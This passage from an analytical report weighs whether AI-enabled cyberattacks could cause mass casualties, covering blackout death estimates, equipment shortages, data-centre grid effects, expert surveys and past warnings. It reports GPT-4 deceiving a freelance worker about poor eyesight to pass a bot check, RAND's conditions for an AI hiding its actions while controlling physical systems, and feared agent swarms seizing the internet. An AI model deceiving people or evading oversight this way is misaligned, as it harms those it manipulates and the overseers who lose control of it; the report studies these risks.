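Lloyd's scenario has more than twice as much financial damage as GovAI's but little more than half as many deaths. Estimates of deaths based on damage alone therefore depend heavily on which scenario is used. For an attack that caused $100 billion in damage, the ratio of deaths to damage in Lloyd's scenario would give 1,700 deaths, while GovAI's would give 7,900.

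The second row matters more for casualties than the headline scenarios. On these assumptions, a blackout would need to be only about 30 times as large as Ukraine's to cause 50 deaths, not ten thousand times. It would cost about $0.6 billion, below even the $1 billion threshold in California's law. A company that watched only for attacks causing $10 billion or more in damage could overlook blackouts that kill hundreds of people.

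Official planners have sometimes assumed no deaths. *Physical Attack on the Power Grid*, a US government risk assessment, gives zero fatalities in its low, best and high estimates, and at most 400 injuries. Its high estimate is for a one-day outage with effects like those of the 2003 blackout, which caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone.

New York's death rate could still be far too low for a longer attack. The city regained power in about a day, before most people ran short of food or medicine, and outside help was close by. If 100 million people lost power for a week, hospitals would need more generator fuel just as everyone else wanted it, and there would be fewer unaffected places to send patients. Water systems might also fail. The daily death rate might then climb throughout the week.

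The estimate could also be too high. People who depend on electric breathing equipment are in most danger in the first hours, and those who survive or reach a hospital do not face the same risk again each day. Families can move a frail relative once they realise the outage will last. New York's blackout also happened in August, in a city with many tall buildings, whereas Spain's blackout in mild weather may have caused almost no lasting rise in deaths. Puerto Rico's similar daily rate gives only limited support for multiplying daily deaths by the length of the outage, because the hurricane itself caused many of those deaths.

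### A blackout in a heat wave

A simulation of blackouts during heat waves shows how large these errors could be. In 2023 Brian Stone and colleagues modelled the hourly indoor and outdoor temperatures that residents of Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix would experience if the power failed for several days during a heat wave. They applied estimates of how deaths and illness rise with temperature. The simulated blackout more than doubled heat-related deaths in all three cities compared with the same heat wave with the power on.

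About six people died in the Atlanta simulation, 221 in Detroit and more than 13,000 in Phoenix, where about 800,000 people, half the city, needed emergency care. For an outage of two to five days, New York's death rate would give 11 to 28 deaths in Atlanta and 36 to 90 in Phoenix. These estimates are higher than the simulated toll in Atlanta and more than a hundred times lower than the one in Phoenix. However, the simulation includes only deaths from heat, so Atlanta's full toll would be larger.

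A five-day blackout in Phoenix would cost about $1.1 billion at GovAI's price. That is roughly 1% of the damage in the $100 billion scenario, but the blackout would kill more people than the entire scenario would at New York's rate. If the simulation is even approximately right, the death toll depends more on when and where an attack happens than on how much economic damage it does.

One reason to doubt the Phoenix figure is that no large American city has lost its cooling for days in such heat, so the researchers had to extrapolate the relationship between heat and death beyond most of the evidence for it. The figure is also far higher than recent heat deaths in the area. In the summer of 2023, heat contributed to 645 deaths in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and has almost three times its population. The simulation has 20 times as many deaths in Phoenix in a few days.

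The simulated death toll for Phoenix may be too high. The 2021 heat wave in British Columbia, where many homes had no air conditioning, killed 619 people, nearly all of them indoors, in a province of about 5 million. That is about 120 deaths per million people, compared with more than 8,000 per million in the simulation. Phoenix gets considerably hotter than Vancouver, so its rate should be higher, but perhaps not almost 70 times higher. Many Phoenix residents could also drive somewhere cooler if they had fuel. But even a tenth of the simulated toll would be 1,300 deaths, about 26 times the mass-casualty threshold.

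### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

People who warn about attacks on the grid often say that nine in ten Americans would die within a year of losing electricity, a figure that goes back to a novel. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon exploded high above the country destroys its electronics and 90% of the population is dead a year later. When Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, William Graham, who chaired a government commission on such attacks, said it was "in the correct range".

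Graham explained briefly that the country had about 300 million people, few of whom could provide their own food, and that about 30 million might survive in a basically rural economy. He also said that there was no experience of losing the infrastructure of so large a country. In 2017 he and a colleague, Peter Pry, told Congress that such an attack could kill up to 90% of Americans. By then people treated the number as an expert estimate, but no published calculation of deaths supported it.

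The historical argument does not support 30 million as a limit. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860. It had 76 million by 1900, when very few homes had electricity, and 123 million by 1930, when only about one farm in ten had it. But Americans then had horses, steam engines and hand pumps, which are now mostly gone, so many people might die while the country adapted, though we can't estimate how many from history.

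The United States also has enough food. After the autumn harvest, American farms and silos usually hold about 300 million tonnes of maize. Feeding the whole population of about 340 million 0.7 kilograms a day, or roughly 2,400 calories each, would take 87 million tonnes a year. People could still starve if nobody had the fuel to move the grain, and a diet of maize alone would make many of them ill. Cities would probably run out of safe water before food.

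Applying New York's rate to the whole country for a year gives about 1.4 million deaths, or 0.4% of the population. About 0.1% of Puerto Ricans died as a result of Hurricane Maria and the months without power that followed. Both figures are probably much too low for a national collapse, because a whole country without power would have far less outside help than Puerto Rico, which received food, fuel and repair crews. The evidence is compatible with a death toll in the millions or well above that, but it doesn't particularly support 90%.

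The claim also concerns a different kind of attack. Forstchen's weapon disables cars and backup generators as well as the grid, while a cyberattack on the grid would leave most lorries and diesel generators working. To match Forstchen's scenario, a cyberattack would have to keep all 340 million Americans without power for a year. That is almost 180 times the disruption in GovAI's scenario and about 900,000 times that in Ukraine in 2015. No scenario here explains how attackers could prevent repairs for that long.

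## Energy, materials and equipment as limits on harm and recovery

Software cannot hurt anyone until it moves a machine, releases a material or influences a person. Some analysts conclude that digital harm cannot cause mass death without physical means, which are slow to build, scarce, fixed in place and guarded. This argument is strong for attacks that require making something new, but much weaker for attacks that only need to stop a service people already rely on. Once a service has stopped, the same scarcity slows recovery, because victims need transformers, fuel and chemicals to restore it.

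### The argument from physical means

Most machines can injure only the people near them. The generator in the Aurora test could have killed a mechanic beside it but nobody in the next street. An attacker who wants to hurt more than 50 people by force must find a site where many people are within reach or attack many sites at once. Sites that hold enough energy or poison to harm a crowd usually have fences, mechanical relief valves and trained staff. Building a new source of danger, such as a weapons factory, takes materials and months of work, no matter how fast the software runs.

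RAND applied this reasoning to the most extreme case in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways that AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed to be wiped out. They judged that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change.

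The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

These requirements offer much less reassurance about a mass-casualty event. Fifty people are about one in 160 million of the world's population. An attacker who wants to kill fifty people does not need an AI that can outlast civilisation, and a person can give the AI its aim. Control of a physical system and enough time undetected might be sufficient. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to RAND, AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the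 power to make decisions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

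Electricity companies have been slow to adopt AI. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Slow adoption gives some protection because attackers can't hijack AI controllers that utilities haven't installed.

But slow organisational change probably hinders defenders more than attackers. A utility may have to test a new controller, train its staff and wait for a maintenance shutdown before replacing an old one, while a criminal gang can change its methods in an afternoon. Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis with bottlenecks but do not treat them as a reason for complacency, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

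### Using machines and people that already exist

An attacker can cause harm using energy already present in the target's equipment. The refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, for instance, already carried enough electricity to start fires. Cutting off a service requires even less from the attacker, because winter cold or untreated illness then harms people. For example, an attacker who stops a heating network needs neither explosives nor access to the homes it serves.

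People can also provide the physical means. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job over Telegram from people linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and a court later jailed him for 17 years. Other helpers may not understand what they are doing. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and later said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Blackmail can also force people to cause physical harm, as when sexual extortionists order their victims to hurt themselves.

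None of these cases depended on AI. The closest experimental evidence is a 2023 safety test in which GPT-4, with help from researchers, pretended to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The test shows that a model can recruit someone by deception, but the task was harmless and took a few minutes, so the result is not evidence that a model could get many people to do something dangerous.

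Each extra recruit also makes a plot harder to hide. If each has an independent 5% chance of being caught or telling someone beforehand, a plot with 20 recruits has a 36% chance of staying secret. With 100 recruits, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Robots could eventually reduce the need to recruit people. RAND warns that a single software update may be enough to let AI-enabled adversaries act physically through millions of robots, though existing safety practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

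The two arguments apply to different steps between a digital act and an injury:

| Step | Physical limit on the attacker | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Very little | None needed |
| Producing an effect | The machine must be able to do harm | Stop a service, or recruit someone |
| Reaching people | Most machines endanger only those nearby | Use a service that many people need |
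| Defeating safeguards | Mechanical devices and alert staff | Deceive, bribe or threaten staff |
| Prolonging the harm | Crews can repair or bypass equipment | Shortages may delay repairs |

The case that physical limits prevent harm is strongest for safeguards such as mechanical brakes, which a forged message cannot release. Physical limits offer much less protection once a service has failed, when the number of deaths depends largely on how long the service takes to restore.

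### Restarting a dead grid

A power station usually needs electricity before it can generate any, because its pumps, fans and controls must be running first. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own diesel engines. They call this a black start. The first station sends power along a chosen line to a larger station, which then starts.

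Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand must stay almost equal. As a rule of thumb, a block's demand should be no more than about 5% of the generating capacity then running. With 200 megawatts running, engineers can add about 10 megawatts at a time. If each home draws 3 kilowatts because its heater and refrigerator start together, 10 megawatts supplies only about 3,300 homes. When several of these small grids are stable, engineers synchronise and connect them.

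With most equipment intact, restoring power took about 16 hours in Spain in 2025, though many customers had power back sooner, and less than a day in Italy in 2003. It could take much longer in bad weather, including the cold that makes a blackout deadly. In February 2021, the Texas grid came within about four and a half minutes of a total collapse, and more than half of the 28 generating units that were supposed to restart it had trouble at some point during the storm.

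A cyberattack would add its own delays. Before reconnecting a substation, engineers need to know that its readings are correct and that an intruder cannot reopen the switches. They also need to talk to crews in the field, but the backup batteries in substations and at mobile phone masts may last only hours. Crews can operate switches by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, although a large grid has far more sites to visit.

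### Replacing large transformers

If an attack destroyed grid equipment, operators would have to replace it as well as restart the grid. The hardest items to replace include large transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. Manufacturers typically build each one to order. Some weigh several hundred tonnes, so moving them may require special railway wagons.

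POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that buyers surveyed in the second quarter of 2025 faced average waits of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (nearly three years) for those that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026, the wait for some high-capacity units had reached four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

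Factories cannot expand quickly. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) reports that the machinery for a new production line can take two to four years to arrive. Engineers need training in custom designs, and the special steel for transformer cores is in short supply. Manufacturers are also wary of investing because demand was flat for years and they fear it will fall again. Even so, several new American plants are due to open in 2027 and 2028.

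Analysts disagree about how bad the transformer shortage is. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supplies of power transformers were 30% short of demand in 2025, but POWER also quotes brokers who say that there is no real shortage and that utilities are buying badly. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, describes a Johns Hopkins University study that projects a shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if electricity demand stays high, or about 25% if trade is also disrupted. If demand grows modestly, there would be enough transformers, but other grid equipment would still run short.

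AI data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall, Tuddenham reports. Yury Dvorkin, one of the two researchers, expects manufacturers to serve the highest bidder first, which might be a data-centre company rather than a small utility. Building data centres for AI could therefore slow recovery from an attack, even if the attacker never used AI.

However, power can return before a new transformer arrives, even when the wait is four years, because utilities keep some spares, lend them to each other and send power around a broken site. In a 2012 exercise, the US government and its partners moved three emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. Manufacturers could also give urgent orders priority over new projects.

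These measures would work if a few transformers were lost but might not if dozens were. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend making designs more standard, so that one transformer can replace another, and adding sensors that show when a unit is overloaded. The evidence shows how slow it would be to replace large transformers, but it doesn't establish how likely a cyberattack is to destroy one, because none of the attacks described earlier is known to have done so.

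### Diesel and water treatment chemicals

While the grid is down, hospitals depend mainly on diesel generators. A generator supplying one megawatt, enough for a medium-sized hospital, burns about 6,500 litres a day. A tanker carrying 30,000 litres would keep it running for four to five days. American hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but this does not mean that every hospital stores 96 hours of fuel.

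Generators also break down. Jeffrey Marqusee and Donald Jenket estimated in 2020 that a well-maintained emergency generator had about an 80% chance of running for two weeks without failing. A hospital that needs only one of its two generators has a 96% chance of keeping power that long, if the two fail independently. The chance is lower if both draw on the same contaminated fuel tank.

In GovAI's scenario of a week without power for 100 million people, about 1,800 hospitals would be affected, assuming hospitals are spread evenly across the population. If each drew one megawatt from diesel generators, together they would need nearly 12 million litres of diesel a day. That is about 2% of what the United States normally burns in a day, so the country would have enough. The difficulty would be delivering it to the hospitals, because fuel depots need electricity to load tankers and drivers need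 working phones and passable roads.

Water plants store more days' worth of chemicals than hospitals do of fuel. They use coagulants, which make dirt clump together so that filters can remove it, and usually chlorine to kill germs. Design standards that many American states follow recommend space for at least 30 days' supply. A full store would outlast most blackouts, although the liquid bleach many plants use loses strength over weeks, especially in warm weather.

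Power cuts can also stop chlorine production, because factories make chlorine by passing electricity through salt water. In June 2021, an electrical failure halted a chlorine plant in Washington state, and officials in Oregon asked people in some towns to water their lawns less until deliveries recovered. In a blackout lasting several weeks, many towns would need chlorine while nearby factories had no power to make it. In outages of a few days, keeping pumps running matters much more than getting chemical deliveries, especially once stored water runs out.

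### Coordinating the response

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* makes five proposals for responding to an attack on several essential services at once:

- helping federal agencies and the military work together;
- expanding the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum for agencies during a major incident;
- keeping information moving between the federal government, companies and local governments;
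- sharing intelligence about threats in real time;
- encouraging companies to develop AI that detects and limits attacks.

CSIS's most concrete suggestion is a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and local officials could meet if the attack had disrupted their communications. CSIS also wants a lead organisation with more authority, since CISA coordinates the national response but lacks clear authority to order other agencies to act. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate.

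These proposals could save lives if a central team sent scarce fuel to the hospitals that needed it most, rather than to those that asked first, but they would not increase the supply of transformers or diesel. Sharing intelligence may help the smallest utilities less. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior energy official, told McDonnell that some have one person working on IT, who is expected to keep foreign governments out of the utility's systems.

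### AI's dependence on electricity

Data centres need power, cooling, and new chips to replace those that fail. In a blackout, batteries would take over at once, followed in most cases by diesel generators, but the generators need fuel deliveries. A long blackout would therefore disable much of the AI in the affected area.

This dependence would limit an AI that tried to keep operating without people, which is the last of RAND's four requirements. It would limit an ordinary attacker much less, because the attacker's model could be running in another country. Even in the blackout area, an attacker could run some models that anyone can download on a server with eight AI chips. The server would draw only about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator could supply with less than 100 litres of fuel a day. Defenders might be worse off, because a local hospital or utility would lose access to online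 AI tools if its connection failed.

Data centres would also compete with hospitals for diesel. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres in Virginia using 3.8 gigawatts disconnected from the grid on 22 July 2026. They soon reconnected. If they had stayed on diesel at full power, they would have burned about 25 million litres a day, as much as 3,800 hospitals using one megawatt each.

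### Data centres and the stability of the grid

A much smaller disconnection in Virginia had already worried grid engineers. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device on a high-voltage line failed. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to restore the line, causing six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Nearby data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*, which draws on an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Their own protective systems, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid to keep the computers running.

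When a large load disappears, power stations are suddenly producing too much, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. The frequency went from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. Neither change endangered the grid, but losing a much larger load could push frequency or voltage so high that power stations disconnected to avoid damage, leaving the grid short of power.

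The July 2026 event was about two and a half times as large. Sensors detected the disturbance from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). A local utility traced it to failed equipment on a transmission line, and operators stabilised the grid within minutes, without a widespread blackout (theenergynewsbeat, *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*). The two events are good evidence that data centres can respond together to a single fault. They are also evidence that the grid can absorb a disturbance of at least 3.8 gigawatts, but they do not show how much more it could take.

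NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load NERC studied would behave in a disturbance. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, each sent proposals to federal regulators in November. PJM had been considering requiring data centres to stay connected through brief faults.

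Data centres are likely to put more strain on electricity supplies. They used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

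Forecasts from the power industry can be much higher than the agency's. SAN reports that large users in North America, mostly data centres, could need up to 300 gigawatts more between 2028 and 2030. The agency's projected increase for the whole world works out to an average of about 59 gigawatts. The first figure is capacity and the second is average use, but that difference can't explain a fivefold gap. Many of the planned data centres will probably never open.

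Data centres could also make the grid easier to run. CSIS cites research suggesting that up to 100 gigawatts of data centres could connect with little new generating capacity if they reduced their demand when the grid was under stress. Companies are testing this at three sites.

### Deaths from air pollution

Generating electricity for AI may already be killing people without any attack or power cut. Coal and gas plants release fine particles, as well as gases that form more particles in the air. These particles contribute to heart and lung disease. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated that pollution from American data centres could cause up to about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030.

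The researchers estimated how much pollution the data centres' electricity and backup generators would produce, used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to predict where it would spread, and applied published estimates of how exposure affects death rates. The result depends on how fast data centres grow and which power stations supply them. There would be fewer deaths than estimated if companies built enough clean generation to meet the new demand, and more if the demand kept old coal plants open. The estimate covers all data centres, so if AI used half of their electricity, its share would be about 650 deaths.

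Even 650 deaths a year would be more than 50 times the annual toll that Neprash and colleagues estimated for hospital ransomware among Medicare patients. But no digital act causes these deaths, and they are too spread out to count as a mass-casualty event.

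## Expert surveys, warnings and their track record

Laboratory tests and scenario models each cover only part of the chain from a digital act to mass casualties, so estimates of the probability of the whole chain usually have to come from experts. Most experts who spoke publicly in 2026 expected AI to make cyberattacks worse, but few said how many people would be hurt. Similar warnings since 1991 have been wrong, or at least early.

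### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel repeatedly and show members each other's answers so that they can revise their own. The researchers questioned 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited panel members through email invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

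Of the 826 people invited by email or through a colleague, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than others do.

Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy.

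One of the 24 risks combined cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. On average, the panel put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12% if they took cost-effective precautions. About 27% of the panel named this risk among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other.

The 21% figure covers biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a $100 billion loss counts even if nobody is hurt, so it is not the chance that a cyberattack will kill a million people. An attack that killed 60 people, however, would be two levels below catastrophic, because the scale puts 1 to 99 casualties in its middle level.

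The 95% interval around the 21% average (15 to 28%) describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, which an average can hide. If a quarter of a panel said 60% and the rest said 8%, the average would be 21%, even though nobody gave an estimate close to that.

The panel members were specialists in AI risk, and the researchers did not choose them for their forecasting accuracy. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the results.

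### The warnings of 2026

In February, reporters for Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Because the question presupposed an attack, the answers are better evidence of what experts fear than of how likely such an attack is.

Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, feared that attackers would turn off the lights and disable the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was most worried about healthcare. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on one industry or a few targets, because using up the best weapons on everything would make no sense. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, thought a government that had broken into food or water systems might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. Michael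 Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain that an attack on a new scale was coming, but he was vague about when ("Maybe one year, five years?").

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much shorter timeline in September, after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but did not estimate deaths.

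*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists were divided. Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify called a takeover of the internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, said that a swarm of AI agents would cost more to run than a botnet, because the swarm needs AI models and computing power, while hijacked devices cost a botnet's owner almost nothing. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off. Others thought that a swarm could do billions of dollars of damage without a takeover, by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

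Amodei's position could bias him in more than one way. RMF24's *Szef Anthropic ostrzega świat* reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to end open-source development and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. But Amodei proposed slowing his own company and committed it to letting in outside evaluators. This weakens the accusation, although a leading company may lose less from a slowdown than its rivals.

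Fortune (2026) judges that he has been largely accurate about when certain AI capabilities would arrive but less reliable about their effects. In March 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of software code within three to six months, which proved largely true at Anthropic. A forecast of catastrophic damage has to be right about both capabilities and effects.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malicious software against the country's power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. On the NCSC's fixed scale for such phrases, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% and "likely" means 55 to 75%. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, described the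 attack as only "likely".

The forecast could come true without hurting anyone, for example if ransomware locked an airport's payroll computers. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI would let attackers exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale but had not created new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC wants organisations to spend more on security, so it has a reason to sound urgent. But it also sees intelligence that outsiders do not, and its use of a fixed scale makes exaggeration easier to detect later.

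Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in October that AI-powered attacks on power, water, banking or the internet were plausible within a year. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. The Tom's Guide article *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that he presented no evidence for the one-year period. The advice is sensible anyway, because storms also cut off power and water.

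### Three kinds of scepticism

The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known case against fears of cyberwar in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book. Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, aim to force an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions. Rid saw political cyberattacks as new forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion, and thought they might even reduce violence by letting a state disable a machine instead of bombing it. He also stressed that code carries no explosive charge and can hurt people only indirectly.

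Much of Rid's argument has held up, since no cyberattack on machinery is confirmed to have killed anyone. Ransomware has very probably killed dozens of American hospital patients, but the gangs behind it wanted money and Rid's argument is about war, so those deaths do not contradict him. They do show that people can die from cyberattacks that fall well short of war.

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), the communication researcher Sean Lawson criticised the doom scenarios, many of which assume that people will panic and society will collapse. He argued that research on disasters, blackouts and the bombing of cities shows that people mostly cope and help each other. He feared that planning for doom would encourage a military response and draw attention away from local resilience and repair. The blackouts described earlier support his view of panic, but about 90 New Yorkers died in the 2003 blackout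 even though people there were mostly orderly.

Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, doubts the AI leaders' scenarios but still thinks the danger is real. He told the Financial Times in November 2026 that the threat was less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most of them realise, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* reports that he is one of many specialists who think talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the attacks people are already carrying out with AI's help.

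Lee expects attacks on industrial equipment to kill people, partly because Russian groups could use AI to analyse what they have learned from years of operations, including those against Ukraine's grid, and prepare larger operations. Dragos sells protection for such equipment, so Lee has a commercial interest in this warning. The warning is also modest, since a single death would fulfil it.

In the same article, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, described a reasonable worst case in which a larger version of WannaCry or NotPetya, with some AI in it, escaped its makers' control. Even without a hostile swarm or any intention to kill, ambulances would have to turn back and shops would be unable to take payments.

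### Thirty-five years of Pearl Harbor warnings

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told a congressional subcommittee that badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Jamie Gorelick, the US deputy attorney general, told senators in 1996 that a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor would come at some point. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property and kill people. He mentioned derailed trains, contaminated water and a blackout across much of the country.

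The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 killed about 2,400 Americans. No known cyberattack has killed close to that many people, although since Panetta's warning attackers have reached some of the kinds of target he mentioned, including power grids and water systems.

The nearest thing to an exception happened in Lebanon in September 2024, when Israel set off explosives hidden in pagers and radios belonging to members of Hezbollah, an armed group and political party. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000. An electronic message triggered the pagers, but Israeli agents first had to build the bombs and get Hezbollah to buy them. The attack is therefore less like the Pearl Harbor warnings than like Rid's point that code carries no explosive.

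Most of the warnings had no deadline, so they could not be proved wrong. Savage Minds' *The Digital Pandemic*, a sceptical commentary, cites one such warning from 2020, when Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, said a comprehensive cyberattack would make COVID-19 look like a small disturbance.

A few forecasts gave dates, and three of those dates have passed. After a 2002 war game run by the consultancy Gartner and the US Naval War College, 79% of participants thought a strategic cyberattack was likely within two years, but none occurred. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,600 experts, 61% said that by 2025 a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation, meaning significant loss of life or tens of billions of dollars in losses. No attack clearly meets that definition, though NotPetya came fairly close, with $10 billion in losses spread over many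 countries. In 2021 Gartner predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used industrial equipment to harm or kill people, but there is still no confirmed case.

The warnings may have helped prevent the attacks by leading governments and companies to take precautions, but any failed prediction could be defended in the same way.

### What the quiet years show

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that cyber operations have fallen short of what early theorists predicted. It cites Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries, for example, learns less about the target and is more likely to fail or cause unintended effects.

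Bahrami and colleagues argue that such limits come from a shortage of human time and skill, which AI can relieve. They propose comparing how fast attackers do damage with how fast defenders recover. Crews who can restore 20 sites a day will keep up with attackers who disable 15, but if attackers disable 25, the crews fall five sites further behind every day. Short outages could then become long ones, which are much deadlier.

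The argument is weaker where the obstacle is physical, such as a mechanical brake. Defenders can also use AI. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, for instance by fixing software flaws in bulk. Both sides have commercial interests. The paper's lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and Cisco, which sells security products, while Saxe has just co-founded a security company.

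Thirty-five years without a disaster are strong evidence against the view that the risk was both high and constant. If the probability had been 10% every year since 1991, the chance of no disaster so far would have been only 2.5%. At 1% a year, it would have been 70%.

The quiet years tell us much less about next year if attacks are multiplying. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cyber extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, Adevărul reports, which is growth of about 36% a year. Suppose that all attacks had grown at this rate since 1991, and that each had the same small chance of causing a disaster. Next year's attacks would then equal about 36% of all previous attacks combined. With no disaster so far, we can be 95% confident that the expected number over the whole period was below about three, so the upper limit for next year is:

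3 × 0.36 ≈ 1.1 expected disasters

That corresponds to a probability of about two thirds. If the number of attacks had stayed constant, the upper limit would be about 8%. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual risk could be close to zero in either case. A clean record rules out little when most of the attacks are recent, and it rules out even less if AI makes each attack more dangerous.

The record also leaves out weapons that nobody has used. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, told the Financial Times that the public sees the weapons the great powers use, not the ones they have built for later. The past 35 years are consistent both with the view that the danger will always be low and with the view that it was low only until AI improved, so the record cannot show which is right.

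### Which forecasts can be checked

The main forecasts that are still open vary greatly in how easy they would be to check.

| Forecaster | Deadline | What would fulfil the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2027 | A swarm capable of taking over the internet |
| NCSC | 2028 | Ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware |
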